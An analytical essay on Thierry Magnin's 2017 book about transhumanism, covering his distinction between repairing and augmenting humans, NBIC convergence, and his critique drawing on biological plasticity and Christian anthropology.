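# Thierry Magnin's "Penser l'humain au temps de l'homme augmenté" (2017)

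## The author, the book and the technologies it starts from

Thierry Magnin's *Penser l'humain au temps de l'homme augmenté* (2017) is a French book on transhumanism, the movement that considers it possible and desirable to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing and death. The title means roughly "thinking about the human in the age of the augmented human". Magnin, a physicist, theologian and Catholic priest, accepts technologies that repair people and many that would improve them. He rejects the aim of leaving the human condition behind because he thinks this aim depends on too limited a picture of what a human being is.

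Magnin, born in 1953, holds doctorates in physics and in theology. The library database RelBib, in its entry *Magnin, Thierry 1953-*, lists titles by him in both fields, including *Advances in corrosion-deformation interactions* and *Entre science et religion*. He is a priest of the diocese of Saint-Étienne, and he was rector of the Catholic University of Lyon when the book came out. He still held that post in November 2018, when the French bishops elected him secretary general of their conference, according to the Conférence des évêques de France's *Une assemblée marquée par la rencontre des personnes victimes de pédophilie* (2018). He later moved to the Catholic University of Lille as deputy president-rector for the humanities and student life, and retired from the university in 2025 (Université Catholique de Lille, 2025).

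### The book and its two questions

Albin Michel published *Penser l'humain au temps de l'homme augmenté* on 29 March 2017, with the subtitle *Face aux défis du transhumanisme* ("Facing the challenges of transhumanism"). The book has 295 numbered pages, though booksellers list 304. In its blurb, the publisher asks what a human being is once intelligent machines can replace every organ, or even take over the psyche, and whether Christian anthropology, the account of human nature in Christian theology, can help people meet these changes with confidence. Neither the trade listing nor the library record includes a table of contents, and the only chapter Magnin himself cites by number is the fourth, on how biology and psychic life affect each other.

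Magnin returned to the book's main points in two short texts. The fuller one, *Prendre soin de l'humain « robuste et vulnérable » au temps des technosciences* (Magnin, 2017), is a twelve-page article in issue 47 of the journal *Plastir*. In it, he states that he is taking up some essential points of the book. The other, *De la robustesse du cyborg à la vulnérabilité de l'humain*, is five pages long and undated. Magnin signs it as rector in Lyon and calls the book recent.

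These two texts are a decent guide to the book's main line, but at seventeen pages to the book's three hundred, they leave out much of its detail and evidence. They are also not independent of each other, since whole paragraphs are nearly the same in both, down to the examples. Magnin certainly holds the claims he makes in them, but, chapter 4 aside, we can't tell where in the book he argues for them or at what length. The articles may also make the book look less theological than it is. The publisher's short blurb ends with a question about Christian anthropology, while in the articles Magnin mentions the Christian tradition by name only briefly, after discussing the biology.

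In both texts, Magnin raises two groups of questions about the technologies. The first is practical. How can people welcome the technologies without demonising them, choose the uses that really serve human beings, and refuse the rest? What ethics does this require, and which international bodies could regulate the field? The second group concerns the idea of the human. How should people think about human beings when technology can act on the genome, the brain and the whole body, and make lasting changes to human nature? What happens to the older humanisms, and what would a new one look like?

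Magnin states this as the aim of his book directly after the question about a new humanism, so the second group is probably nearer the book's centre, as one would guess from the title. The first group depends on it in any case. To decide whether a brain implant "serves" the person who has it, one needs some idea of what is good for a person beyond a higher score on a memory test. A regulator without one will tend to rely on whatever is easy to measure.

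### Transhumanism, the posthuman and technoscience

The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957. He envisaged an artificial evolution of humanity through a "positive" eugenics that would create differences, whereas the older kind eliminated people, according to a 2021 piece on the philosopher Thierry Hoquet in the French review *La Vie des idées*. Huxley's programme was about heredity, while the transhumanism Magnin argues with is mostly about machines. In the *Plastir* article, Magnin describes currents that aim to make people stronger and more intelligent and to let them live longer, perhaps indefinitely. He takes immortality to be their ultimate goal, citing *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004), by Ray Kurzweil and Terry Grossman. He also mentions specialists in artificial intelligence who dream of uploading the mind to a computer or a robot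 to get rid of an ageing body.

Herbrechter (2025), in *Humanisme, Post- et trans-*, similarly describes the programme as a rebellion against the "biological misery" of human nature, such as illness, age and mortality. But Magnin describes the radical end of the movement. He first refers to "certain currents", but two sentences later he drops the qualification and presents "transhumanist ideology" in general as an effort to surpass a species considered too imperfect. Someone who wants twenty more healthy years and a better memory, without wanting to stop being human, could fairly call themselves a transhumanist. Much of Magnin's criticism wouldn't apply to them, and he might even agree with them about improving memory.

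Other French writers had already written about the subject. The reviewer in La Vie des idées (2018) thought that transhumanism had so far received little properly philosophical analysis, and that those who had attempted one were all very critical. Jean-Michel Besnier, in *Demain les posthumains* (2009), saw in it a return of Gnostic dualism, the ancient doctrine that spirit is good and trapped in bad matter. Éric Sadin, in *L'humanité augmentée* (2013), saw a digitisation of life. Magnin partly shares their criticism, and he relies on a later book of Besnier's, *L'homme simplifié* (2012). He differs from them at least in his starting point, a list of medical devices that he clearly welcomes.

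A posthuman is a being so changed by technology that it would no longer count as human. In *Quelle médecine pour l'homme augmenté*, Klein defines it as a being whose essential characteristics are no longer commensurable with the ones we know. Whether a being is posthuman under this definition depends on which characteristics are essential. An uploaded mind would still be human if intelligence were the only essential characteristic, but not if having a body that ages and learns were also essential. André Comte-Sponville, in the foreword to Besnier's *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain* (2023), thinks of a new species, which might consist of cyborgs, bionic beings or algorithms.

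The related word "posthumanism" causes some confusion. Herbrechter wants it kept strictly apart from transhumanism, and many scholars use it for a critique of the humanist idea of man that need not involve machines. But La Vie des idées, in its review of Hoquet, uses it for the view that evolution matters only because it produced intelligent beings, that what their bodies are made of does not matter, and that mechanical and electronic organs could be a better replacement. Magnin writes "trans/post-humain" with a slash and a question mark, and does not distinguish the terms. This does little harm to his argument, as long as the reader remembers that transhumanism is a programme and the posthuman is the state its radical wing hopes to reach.

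Technoscience is research in which people learn about a thing by making or remaking it. Synthetic biology is the usual example. A researcher who strips down a bacterium's genome to find out which genes it needs also creates a new bacterium. Magnin describes such a researcher as an engineer who simplifies a living thing in order to rebuild, control and use it. He finds this acceptable for bacteria, but worries about people who look at human beings the same way.

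For more on this, Magnin refers readers to *Les vertiges de la technoscience* (2009) by the philosopher Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent. According to the reviewer in La Vie des idées (2010), she warns against assuming that progress means ever more nanotechnology, and calls for a new alliance between science and ethics. Scientists in the tradition of Galileo and Laplace could separate nature and its laws from human moral conduct. That separation is hard to maintain when researchers design their objects for a purpose from the start. If an ethics committee meets only once the product exists, most of the choices have already been made, which is one reason Magnin's first group of questions is harder than it looks.

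### NBIC convergence and the report of 2002

Magnin's long list of technologies in the *Plastir* article includes gene therapy, artificial DNA and whole artificial genomes, nanomedicines, implants for damaged areas of the brain, artificial hearts, cochlear implants for deaf people, and an artificial eye in which a computer takes information from a camera and distance sensors and sends it to the brain through electrodes. He opens with a 2013 McKinsey report on twelve "disruptive" technologies. For the general picture he refers to his earlier book, *Les nouvelles biotechnologies en question* (2013), which laid the groundwork for this one and may explain why he gets through the technical survey so quickly.

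In the book, Magnin mistakenly gives transcranial electrical stimulation as an example of deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. Transcranial stimulation sends a current through the scalp, while deep brain stimulation requires surgically implanted electrodes. The error doesn't affect his argument, and in the shorter text he keeps the point about Parkinson's but drops the example.

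The items on the list have a common origin, he says, in nanotechnology and biotechnology working closely with computing. The usual name for this is NBIC convergence: the joining of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, so that each extends what the others can do to living things. Magnin doesn't use the acronym in either short text. Éditions des Béatitudes' *Fascination des nouvelles technologies et transhumanisme* (2018) is more explicit about it, and treats the joining of the four as the main novelty, more than any one of them. Roughly, they contribute the following:

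- Nanotechnology works on matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. It supplies parts, such as chips and electrode coatings fine enough to sit in living tissue, or particles that carry a drug to one kind of cell.
- Biotechnology supplies ways of reading and altering living material, the genome included, and knowledge of what a body will tolerate.
- Information technology turns signals from the body into data, finds patterns in them and sends commands back.
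- Cognitive science tells the others what to connect to: which regions of the brain prepare a movement, how groups of neurons encode it, how a person learns to use a new device. (Éditions des Béatitudes also puts artificial intelligence under this heading.)

An arm that its user controls directly from the brain, which Magnin mentions in both texts, shows how they combine. In the shorter one Magnin tells of a man of twenty who lost the use of his arms and legs in a motorcycle accident, and whom specialists are fitting with electronic chips so that he can command artificial arms. In paralysis of this kind the brain usually goes on producing commands for movement, and the commands no longer reach the muscles. A device can pick them up and take them round the break:

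1. The user tries to reach for a cup, and neurons in the motor areas of the brain fire. Research on the brain has told the surgeon where to put the electrodes.
2. The electrodes register small changes in voltage. Finer electrodes can record from fewer cells at a time, which gives a clearer signal. The body's reaction matters too, since scar tissue around an implant can weaken the signal over the years.
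3. A computer compares the pattern with patterns from earlier practice sessions and estimates the direction and grip that the user intends.
4. Motors in the arm carry out the estimate, and the user watches and corrects.
5. In some designs, sensors in the hand send signals back to the brain. Magnin says that the arm also makes it possible to recognise shapes, and for a user to do that by touch there has to be some such return path.

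Better software extracts more information from the same electrodes, while better electrodes give the software more data to work with. They also give neuroscientists new data on how the brain encodes movement, which engineers can use to build the next decoder. "Convergence" means ordinary cooperation between disciplines plus this feedback. But the acronym exaggerates the role of some of its parts. The electrodes in the experimental arms of the 2010s mostly had dimensions in micrometres, a thousand times larger than nanometres, and biotechnology in the strict sense played a fairly small part in these arms.

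The reference text for NBIC convergence is *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a June 2002 report that Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited for the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. They proposed treating the four fields as a single programme to improve human abilities. The report covers cognition and communication, health and physical capability, groups and society, national security, and the unification of science and education. Éditions des Béatitudes quotes the report's division of labour, in which cognitive scientists conceive of a thing, nanotechnologists build it, biologists develop it, and computer scientists control it. The "thing" may be a human being or part of one, and according to the French book, convergence therefore makes it possible to act on humans structurally.

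Magnin uses very little of this. He cites the report once, in the *Plastir* article, for its title, which he calls "évocateur" (telling). He writes that a shift is under way in its wake, from the hope of a repaired human to the much more troubling vision of an augmented one, a healthy person whose capacities technology raises. The shorter text has almost the same sentence but doesn't mention the report. So he uses the report as a historical marker, and his argument doesn't depend on its forecasts.

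The citation shows that augmentation had official backing in Washington as well as enthusiasts like Kurzweil. It is weaker as evidence for the slide towards transhumanism that worries Magnin, because raising human performance and abolishing death are different projects. An agency can fund the first for ordinary reasons, such as productivity or defence, without any view on the second.

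## From the repaired human to the augmented human

Magnin thinks people are moving from repairing humans to augmenting them, a shift he calls a *glissement*, or slide. A repaired human is a person whose lost or missing function technology restores. For some, the slide continues past the augmented human to one whom technology has "saved". Magnin puts that word in quotation marks because, to a priest like him, being saved means being delivered from death, which goes well beyond restoring a lost function.

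Magnin illustrates the slide from repair to augmentation more than he argues for it. His examples range from devices for Parkinson's patients to devices for would-be cyborgs. But two of these devices work in almost the same way, though he classes one as repair and the other as augmentation.

### The devices, from Parkinson's disease to a sense of north

Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, which the brain needs to control movement. In deep brain stimulation, a device under the skin of the chest sends electrical pulses to electrodes implanted in the brain. This can reduce tremor and stiffness, though it doesn't stop the disease. Magnin says that doctors use it successfully but that it carries risks. These include bleeding, infection and, in some patients, changes in mood or impulse control.

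The brain-controlled arm and the cochlear implant both bypass an injury. In the implant, a microphone picks up sound, a processor splits it into frequency bands, and electrodes in the inner ear stimulate the auditory nerve in place of the damaged cells. Users often need months of practice to understand speech with it. Magnin counts both devices as repair, although some Deaf people who sign would deny that they need repairing.

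Magnin next describes a vest that the neuroscientist David Eagleman presented in March 2015. Its small motors turn speech into vibrations on the skin, so it substitutes touch for hearing rather than repairing the ear. Magnin takes the example from Fondation Télécom's *L'Homme augmenté* (2015), a survey of augmentation, and follows its wording closely. In the original, hard-of-hearing people learn a "langage par vibrations", in quotation marks, in a few weeks. Magnin drops the marks, so a reader might think that wearers acquire language itself in that time, when they more plausibly learn a code for words they already know.

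The last device is for people with nothing to repair. According to Magnin, the British company Cyborg Nest has simulated the "inner compass" of certain animals in an electronic chip implanted in humans. The company described its product differently. The North Sense, which cost $350, was a small silicone-coated unit that sat above the skin and vibrated whenever its wearer faced magnetic north. It was fixed to metal bars that a piercer put through the skin, usually on the chest. Liviu Babitz, one of the founders, told Motherboard that it was "not a full implant" and that only ordinary piercings went under the skin. Magnin may have got the idea of an implant from the press. *Artificial Senses for Navigation* (Baart, 2016) described an apparatus "meant to be implanted into the chest", and VICE published *An Artificial Cyborg Implant Has Been Fitted on Humans*.

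The company later gave up even the piercing. In the 2021 podcast interview *Becoming Cyborgs w/ Liviu Babitz*, Babitz told Mason that the piercing had been uncomfortable and unsuccessful, and that the company did not aim to make implants. He cared that the device stayed on, because a sense is always there, unlike a compass, which people take out when they need it. Wearing the device had given him a constant awareness of things like the direction of his son's school.

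The North Sense is much closer to Eagleman's vest than to a brain implant. In both, a sensor picks up something the wearer can't perceive, a motor turns it into vibrations, and the brain learns what they mean. Magnin calls the vest a marvel and expects the North Sense to fascinate or worry his readers, but the main difference is that the vest's wearers lack a sense most people have, while the North Sense's wearers don't. Daniel Lyngholm, Cyborg Nest's chief scientist, describes much the same slide from repair to augmentation as Magnin, but approves of it. He links sensory augmentation to rehabilitation after impairment, and says the company is moving beyond recreating a lost sense towards adding new ones. The slide is real in this case, but it didn't require a new kind of technology or bring anyone closer to immortality.

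### Where Magnin draws the line

Magnin writes that the aim of increasing human capacities is old and not necessarily negative, and he does not draw his line between the vest and the North Sense. Later in the *Plastir* article he lists improvements that he thinks people can welcome. Technology can improve sight, hearing and the sense of orientation and strengthen immune defences, and it could give people more memory and more capacity to handle data. The sense of orientation is what Cyborg Nest was selling. The words about memory and data closely resemble a sentence in the Fondation Télécom survey, where they illustrate an endless search for performance.

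Magnin attaches conditions to augmentation. Someone has to assess the risks, and people need psychological support to make a new capacity part of their lives and to deal with its side effects. A good improvement should develop what he calls, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the "power to be oneself". He gives the example of a student who stimulates their brain and memory before an exam. Magnin reports that some people think this could be beneficial under certain conditions. He doesn't object, but adds that the student will also need to be able to stand back and think about what they have memorised.

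Magnin often finds transhumanist aims dangerous because they seek to take people out of the human condition and promise them "another world" here on earth, without limits and almost without contingency. Contingency means that things happen to us that we didn't choose and that could have gone otherwise, such as an illness or a chance meeting. Much of it reaches us through the body, so the same objection applies to the wish to be rid of the body. Because he objects to the aim rather than the technology, a brain chip and an artificially strengthened immune system may be acceptable on this view, but hoping to leave one's body for a computer is not, even for someone with no device at all.

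Capelle-Dumont (2017) draws the line in much the same place in *Le transhumanisme*, an article on the movement's metaphysics and theology. He says augmented humans already exist and cites the athletes Oscar Pistorius and Aimée Mullins, who run on prosthetic legs. He argues that they don't change our idea of the human being and that a "qualitative leap" separates them from the transhumanist project.

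### Kurzweil, uploading and the transhumanists' own words

This line is only useful if Magnin is right about what transhumanists aim at, but he doesn't quote any transhumanist thinkers in the two articles. He cites Kurzweil and Grossman's *Fantastic Voyage* in a footnote with no quotation or page number, so it's impossible to tell from the note how well he knows the book. Beside it he cites two academic studies, by Hava Tirosh-Samuelson (2011) and by Nicolas Le Dévédec and Fany Guis (2013), which he uses as surveys of the subject. Kurzweil and Grossman's route to living forever starts with fairly ordinary preventive medicine. They argue that diet, supplements and medical tests can keep people alive until biotechnology can extend their lives further, and that nanotechnology will then take over.

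Magnin doesn't name anyone who hopes to upload the mind, and he considers only the motive he sees in them, the wish to be rid of the body. Fondation Télécom reports an argument for mind uploading from the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung. If a person is the sum of the connections between their neurons, then an exact enough record of those connections would make it possible to save the person, copy them and load them into a machine. Magnin's view of the body gives him reason to reject the premise that a person is the sum of these connections, but he doesn't discuss that premise here.

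He also writes of becoming the "designers of our evolution", again in quotation marks and without a source. The phrase almost certainly comes from "Design Your Evolution", which Baart identifies as Cyborg Nest's slogan. Magnin quotes the slogan a few lines earlier, along with text from the company's website about pioneers who will become cyborgs. Cyborg Nest, which was advertising a vibrating compass, is the only advocate of augmentation he quotes at any length. The other people he quotes directly include Besnier, the spiritual writer Maurice Zundel and the science writer Joël de Rosnay, and he doesn't present any of them as transhumanists. The book is much longer and may do better.

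Transhumanists' statements confirm part of his account. Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Declaration* (2009), first drafted in 1998, envisages overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and our confinement to Earth. Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Manifesto* (1983, since revised several times) calls ageing a disease and augmentation essential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists a radically longer healthy life, the end of disease and of unnecessary suffering, and greater intellectual, physical and emotional capacities. Max More, whom Capelle-Dumont quotes, defines transhumanism as a class of philosophies that aim to guide us towards a posthuman condition.

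But Magnin leaves out that the Declaration also warns that people may misuse new technologies, denies that all change is progress, and calls for solidarity with people everywhere. It also says individuals should be free to choose which enhancements to use. Magnin could have read all this in the Fondation Télécom survey he cites for Eagleman's vest, which reprints much of the Declaration in French. The French Transhumanist Association is more moderate still in tone. According to its entry in a members' directory, Live Forever Club's *AFT*, it wants to extend healthy life radically while protecting the environment, paying attention to health risks and serving social justice. Its website says that technology can make a human being "more human", as Revue Politique et Parlementaire notes. The association may be wrong about where its project leads, but Magnin would have to show this, and in the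 articles he mostly assumes it.

"Immortality" is also too strong a word for what many of them want. In *Humain, transhumain*, a 2018 review of a book by the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, Deprez distinguishes immortality from "amortality". An amortal person wouldn't die of illness or old age but could still die in an accident, and might well fear such contingency more than we do because they would have more years to lose.

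Magnin's account of uploading is better supported. Hottois, who is sympathetic to transhumanism, calls uploading "central" to posthumanism, even though many people find the idea far-fetched. Other French critics are harsher than Magnin. Rey (2020), in *Le serpenteau transhumaniste*, says that the promises of immortality and uploading are not serious, and that they help business by keeping up the public's faith in innovation. Magnin at least treats these hopes as deserving an answer. I think his picture is fair to Kurzweil and More but unfair to the French association.

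### Reading glasses, vaccines and Hottois's objection

The distinction between repair and augmentation is much less clear than Magnin's series of devices suggests. Fondation Télécom starts with an easy contrast between ordinary spectacles, which compensate for ageing eyes, and contact lenses that could zoom, which would give the wearer a new ability. But what counts as normal changes over time. Heart transplants could at first be seen as augmentation because they lengthened life, and they have since become routine.

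The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed a stricter test, under which an intervention is treatment if it restores a level of functioning typical of the species, and enhancement otherwise. Nearly everyone's near vision gets worse in middle age, so poor near vision is typical of people of sixty, and reading glasses would count as enhancement for them. If we take young adults as the standard instead, glasses are repair, but so is a drug that gives someone of sixty the arteries and memory they had at twenty-five. A large part of the transhumanist programme against ageing would then count as repair too. Vaccines look like augmentation because they give a healthy child a protection the child never had, yet most people regard them as ordinary medicine. Magnin himself welcomes stronger immune defences.

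Healing and enhancement may differ morally even if scientists can't draw a clear line between them. The writer Ramez Naam concludes instead that, without such a line, it is irrational to give the two a different moral status. The philosopher Dominique Lestel, who discusses Naam's argument, compares the problem to making one heap of sand from another, grain by grain. There are two heaps in the end, even though nobody can say when the second one began.

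Hottois's objection goes deeper, because it concerns the idea of the human condition. His book, *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes*, came out in the same year as Magnin's. According to Deprez, he holds that human beings are natural cyborgs, that is, technical beings, and that language is just one of their techniques. In his view, our species has no fixed nature, so freedom includes the right to modify oneself, and the boundary between repair and improvement fades. He also holds that ethics requires us to fight suffering and death, and that the wish not to die is only our natural desire to go on existing. If he is right, it makes little sense to accuse transhumanists of leaving the human condition, since changing ourselves by technical means is part of it. Babitz gave Mason a popular version of the same argument, saying that people merged with technology thousands of years ago,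 starting with things like fire and the wheel.

Magnin doesn't mention Hottois in either article. His best reply would be that he distinguishes between aims, not devices. He can accept that humans have always been technical beings, and that glasses and vaccines blur the boundary between repair and augmentation, without accepting that every purpose is equally good. He can still ask whether someone wants a device to live a limited life better or to stop having a limited life. I think this reply works against Naam, and against Hottois it at least shows that humans' long history of modifying themselves doesn't settle which modifications are wise.

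If only aims matter, moving from repair to augmentation is not in itself a step towards transhumanism, and Magnin's argument that one slides into the other is much weaker. He would need evidence that people who augment themselves tend to start wanting to escape the human condition, and he gives none in the articles.

Aims are also matters of degree, like Lestel's heap of sand. Someone who wants to survive cancer wants to escape a limit, and so does an eighty-year-old who wants ten more good years. If the eighty-year-old wants another ten at ninety, and again every ten years after that, they might end up amortal without ever having aimed at it.

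The reply is least helpful for Magnin's practical question of which uses to refuse. A surgeon can't easily find out whether a patient wants a memory implant to pass an exam or to become posthuman, and the manufacturer may have another aim. Some harms don't involve a transhumanist aim. Magnin's list includes Google Glass, computerised spectacles that people around the wearers rejected as intrusive in 2014, according to Fondation Télécom. Deprez raises a more serious problem in reply to Hottois. When people compete for jobs, they may have only a formal right not to augment themselves, because those who refuse will fall behind. The workers who accept may all simply want to stay employed. Magnin hopes that access to these technologies won't be reserved for a few, but wider access could increase this pressure.

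In *La mesure humaine dans le post et le transhumanisme*, Magnin (2019) asked whether to accept such projects wholesale, reject them all or choose among them, and what criteria should guide such a choice. He looked for these criteria in biology and Christian anthropology.

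## Magnin's argument from biology and the alternative he offers

Magnin's case against leaving the human condition starts from biology. Transhumanists, in his view, admire a kind of strength that would make a living thing less alive. The argument in Magnin's *Plastir* article runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers who work on living things simplify them to a few chosen functions, so as to get as much as possible out of the "living machine".
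2. Transhumanists have picked up this habit and apply it to people, whom they see as sets of biological functions to improve. Jean-Michel Besnier calls the result the "simplified human".
3. Biologists, meanwhile, keep finding that living things are more complex than this. Work on epigenetics and on the brain shows that experience alters biology, as well as the other way round.
4. Experience can do this because living things are plastic: they keep their structure while their surroundings and history change them. Plasticity is a balance between robustness, the ability to maintain oneself against disturbances, and vulnerability, the openness to being changed.
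5. An invulnerable cyborg would have lost this balance, and would therefore be less alive and less human.

Magnin sees a paradox in engineers simplifying living things just as biologists are finding out how complex they are. But his case against the cyborg depends mostly on plasticity. Even if he were wrong about how transhumanists came to think as they do, becoming an invulnerable cyborg could still be bad.

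### Engineers, biologists and the "simplified human"

The contrast between engineers and biologists is too neat, because biologists simplify too. To learn what a gene does, they often disable it in a strain of nearly identical mice and watch what changes, and they have discovered a good deal of life's complexity this way. Engineers can't ignore complexity either, since a cochlear implant is useful only if the brain can learn to interpret its signals.

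Magnin also writes that biology is leaving "functionalism", by which he means the habit of treating an organism as a collection of functions. This claim was at best premature. Five years after Magnin's book, Raimondi (2022), discussing John Stewart's *Breathing Life into Biology*, presented Stewart as attacking a paradigm that was still "hegemonic" in the life sciences. The French bishops' bioethics sheet of February 2018, which Diocèse de Lille (2021) put online, repeats much of Magnin's text and cites chapter 4 of the book, but it makes the more careful claim that biology "seems" to be leaving a functionalism that was too strict.

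Magnin says that the engineer's state of mind has passed into "the head of the transhumanist", but gives no evidence of how it got there. Rey traces transhumanist promises to computer engineers who project their own ideas onto living things. That is a more plausible origin, at least for mind uploading, than work on bacterial genomes. People can get a correct idea from a dubious source, so Magnin still has to show that the simplified picture is wrong.

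Besnier's phrase comes from *L'homme simplifié*, whose subtitle, *Le syndrome de la touche étoile*, refers to the star key on a telephone. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Humain trop inhumain*, he starts from the binary choices of automated phone menus. He describes a "voluntary servitude" that ordinary people put up with, and wants them to assert their complexity and inner life against it. In *Individu et platitude*, he objects in the same spirit to communication tools that lead people to think of themselves as mere senders and receivers of information, and to economists who treat them only as rational agents. In an interview with Labroux-Satabin (2017), he feared that people would agree to shrink their humanity by letting artificial intelligence into every part of life.

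Besnier supports Magnin's general worry better than the specific claim about transhumanists, because dealing with phone menus can turn someone who has no implant and wants none into a simplified human. Magnin's allies also disagree among themselves. Magnin quotes Joël de Rosnay, from a 2010 book written with Fabrice Papillon, on how daily life influences the body. In *Individu et platitude*, Besnier takes the image of a planetary "macro-organism" from the same book, and he treats such images as part of what reduces individuals to replaceable cells.

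### What experience does to genes and brains

A liver cell and a neuron carry almost the same DNA but use different genes. Chemical marks on the DNA and on the proteins it winds around help determine which genes a cell uses. Epigenetics is the study of these marks and related mechanisms, which change how genes work without changing their sequence. Magnin says that nutrition, exercise, stress management, pleasure and social life can affect them. The evidence is good for some behaviour, such as smoking, which leaves marks that researchers can detect in blood, some of which fade after a person quits. It is harder to tell cause from correlation for pleasure and social life.

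Magnin then goes further, writing that what human beings pass on to their descendants "is" partly the fruit of their behaviour. He says this about epigenetics, where the evidence in humans is weak, and not about upbringing and culture, where nobody would disagree. The bishops' sheet changes "is" to "could be", but it also adds the word "genetically", which doesn't fit well with its own footnote that epigenetic influences don't change the structure of genes.

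For a parent's experience to reach later generations by this route, the marks have to survive in eggs or sperm. Mammals erase most of them twice, once when the embryo's future eggs or sperm form and again soon after fertilisation. Some marks escape, and researchers have found inheritance of this kind in plants and worms and, in a few cases, in mice. The human evidence is much less direct:

- People whose mothers conceived them during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 had different marks on a growth gene some sixty years later. But the famine reached them in the womb, so this is an effect of early environment and not of inheritance through the egg.
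- Studies of Överkalix, in northern Sweden, linked the food supply of grandparents in childhood to the mortality of their grandchildren. The samples were small, and families also hand down genes, habits and wealth.

In a 2018 critical review, the geneticist Bernhard Horsthemke stressed how hard it is to separate epigenetic inheritance in humans from genetic, ecological and cultural inheritance. Magnin should have written "could". The mistake does little damage to his argument, which only requires that experience alter biology within one lifetime.

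The brain is a much better example of that. Eleanor Maguire and Katherine Woollett scanned trainee London taxi drivers before and after the years they spent memorising the city's streets. Part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had grown in the trainees who qualified but not in those who failed. Magnin's claim that training changes the connections between neurons is standard in neuroscience.

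But a transhumanist can accept all of this. In the shorter text, Magnin says that we can no longer defend a dualism that separates the biological from the psychological, and most transhumanists would agree, since many of them think the mind is what the brain does. Sebastian Seung's argument for uploading even relies on brain plasticity, since the connections between neurons are worth recording only if experience has shaped them. To reject uploading, Magnin must also claim that the rest of the body and its surroundings are part of the person. The philosopher and psychoanalyst Miguel Benasayag defends that claim in Relations' *Nous ne sommes pas des machines* (2017), arguing that we are bodies rather than having them, and that nobody can isolate the brain from the body or the body from the world.

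### Robustness, vulnerability and the stainless cyborg

Magnin takes the idea of plasticity from *Comment les pattes viennent au serpent* ("How the snake gets its legs", 2004), a book of biology and philosophy by the philosopher Dominique Lambert and the biologist René Rezsöhazy. Lenartowicz (2005), in *Dominique Lambert, René Resöhazy. Comment les pattes viennent au serpent*, traces the book's ideas both to evolutionary developmental biology and to an older French tradition that includes Henri Bergson and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. The main biological discovery was that very different animals, such as flies and mice, share certain short stretches of DNA, about 180 base pairs long, in genes that guide the growth of the embryo. These animals build their bodies with similar genes but use them at different times and places.

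Magnin generalises from this to all living things, which he says have both a structure that keeps them coherent and "structures d'accueil" that let outside influences in. An organism that is too vulnerable may not survive, but one that is too robust can't adapt, which is the problem he sees in the transhumanists' "stainless cyborg".

Magnin uses the verb *évoluer* both for the evolution of a species, which happens because its members differ and some leave more descendants than others, and for the way an individual develops and learns. His argument has to be about individuals. A cyborg that never had children would contribute nothing to evolution, but the same is true of a childless person, and that makes neither of them less alive.

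Also, not all biologists set robustness against adaptability. Larcin (2025) cites the biologist Olivier Hamant, who defines robustness as a system's capacity to stay stable despite fluctuations. Hamant thinks it comes from apparent defects such as slowness, redundancy and inefficiency, which help living things adapt. In his slides, living things build their robustness "against performance". Hamant's view would give Magnin a better objection to some forms of augmentation. A body tuned for maximum output might have no reserves when conditions changed, so its problem would be too little robustness.

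The greater difficulty is the word "vulnerable". Magnin uses it to mean "malleable", and he says this has nothing to do with the fragility of illness, though it may bring some fragility with it. Chatel (2025) also separates vulnerability from infirmity and associates it with plasticity, so Magnin's usage isn't eccentric. But Chatel keeps the meaning of the Latin root *vulnus* (wound), and explains "vulnerable" as "blessable", able to be wounded. Besnier's 2023 lecture uses the term more broadly still, to include the suffering, illness, ageing and death that posthumanists can't bear.

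Transhumanists want to eliminate vulnerability in Besnier's sense, but Magnin's argument from biology shows, at most, that they need vulnerability in the sense of malleability. Someone who never got cancer could still learn Portuguese or change their mind after an argument. Ageing also reduces plasticity, since old people generally learn more slowly and respond less well to vaccines. A treatment that really slowed ageing would therefore probably preserve the capacity Magnin wants to protect.

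Augmentation doesn't have to make a body rigid either. Users of a brain-controlled arm improve with practice, and wearers of Eagleman's vest are supposed to learn its vibrations within weeks. These devices work only because their users' bodies are plastic. Some augmentations could do harm, for instance if a person relied on an implant and stopped exercising an ability, or if a manufacturer went bankrupt and left a patient with hardware that nobody could update. Magnin would be right to ask about such cases, but these harms aren't inherent to augmentation.

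In the shorter text, Magnin says "we postulate" that vulnerability is an intrinsic property of living things. If so, an unchangeable cyborg is less alive almost by definition. The argument then succeeds against that kind of cyborg, but few transhumanists seem to want to become one.

Magnin's step from "less alive" to "less human" in the *Plastir* article is worse. Bacteria are extremely adaptable but not human. If losing plasticity made a person less human, people with advanced dementia would be less human than their grandchildren. Magnin would certainly reject that conclusion, since he says that every human being has all three dimensions, bodily, psychic and spiritual, and he admires disabled people who have found more life and love from within their weakness. He would do better to call the rigid cyborg a poor ideal and drop the idea that humanity comes in degrees.

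### Can biology show how to treat people?

Magnin moves from the fact that living things are vulnerable to the claim that respecting them means caring for that vulnerability. Nothing about how organisms work entails this. Tumour cells are also plastic, which helps them survive chemotherapy, but oncologists feel no duty to protect that plasticity. Magnin must already think that some plastic things deserve care, and he can't have learned which ones from biology.

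David Doat, who wrote a doctoral thesis under Lambert's supervision, is clearer on this point. In *Vulnérabilité, soin et handicap* (2016), he asks separately why human societies take care of their infirm members and why they must do so.

Magnin can partly answer this because he isn't offering a deduction. He calls plasticity a "sign", and in the shorter text he writes that respect for the unity of the three dimensions seems to him "signified and called for" by the links between biology and psychic life. He is equally modest in his 2019 article on criteria, where he brings the biology "into resonance" with Christian anthropology and promises leads ("pistes") towards an answer, not a proof.

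On this reading, the biology makes a view of the human being more credible, and that view supplies the norm. This is a reasonable way to argue, but it gives the biology a smaller role than a reader of the five steps would expect. A weaker practical claim also holds, and a transhumanist doctor could agree with it. Anyone who wants to help a person should take account of how that person's body and mind affect each other, because otherwise the help may fail.

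### The human on the way to fulfilment

Magnin's alternative to the augmented human is the "human on the way to fulfilment", a learner who grows through relations with others. This idea is based on body-psyche-spirit anthropology, the view that a human being is a unity of bodily, psychological and spiritual dimensions that act on one another. The bishops' sheet on the Diocèse de Lille website gives the Christian sources for this view. Saint Paul prays for the Thessalonians' "spirit, soul and body", and Irenaeus, in the second century, says none of the three is the complete human being without the others.

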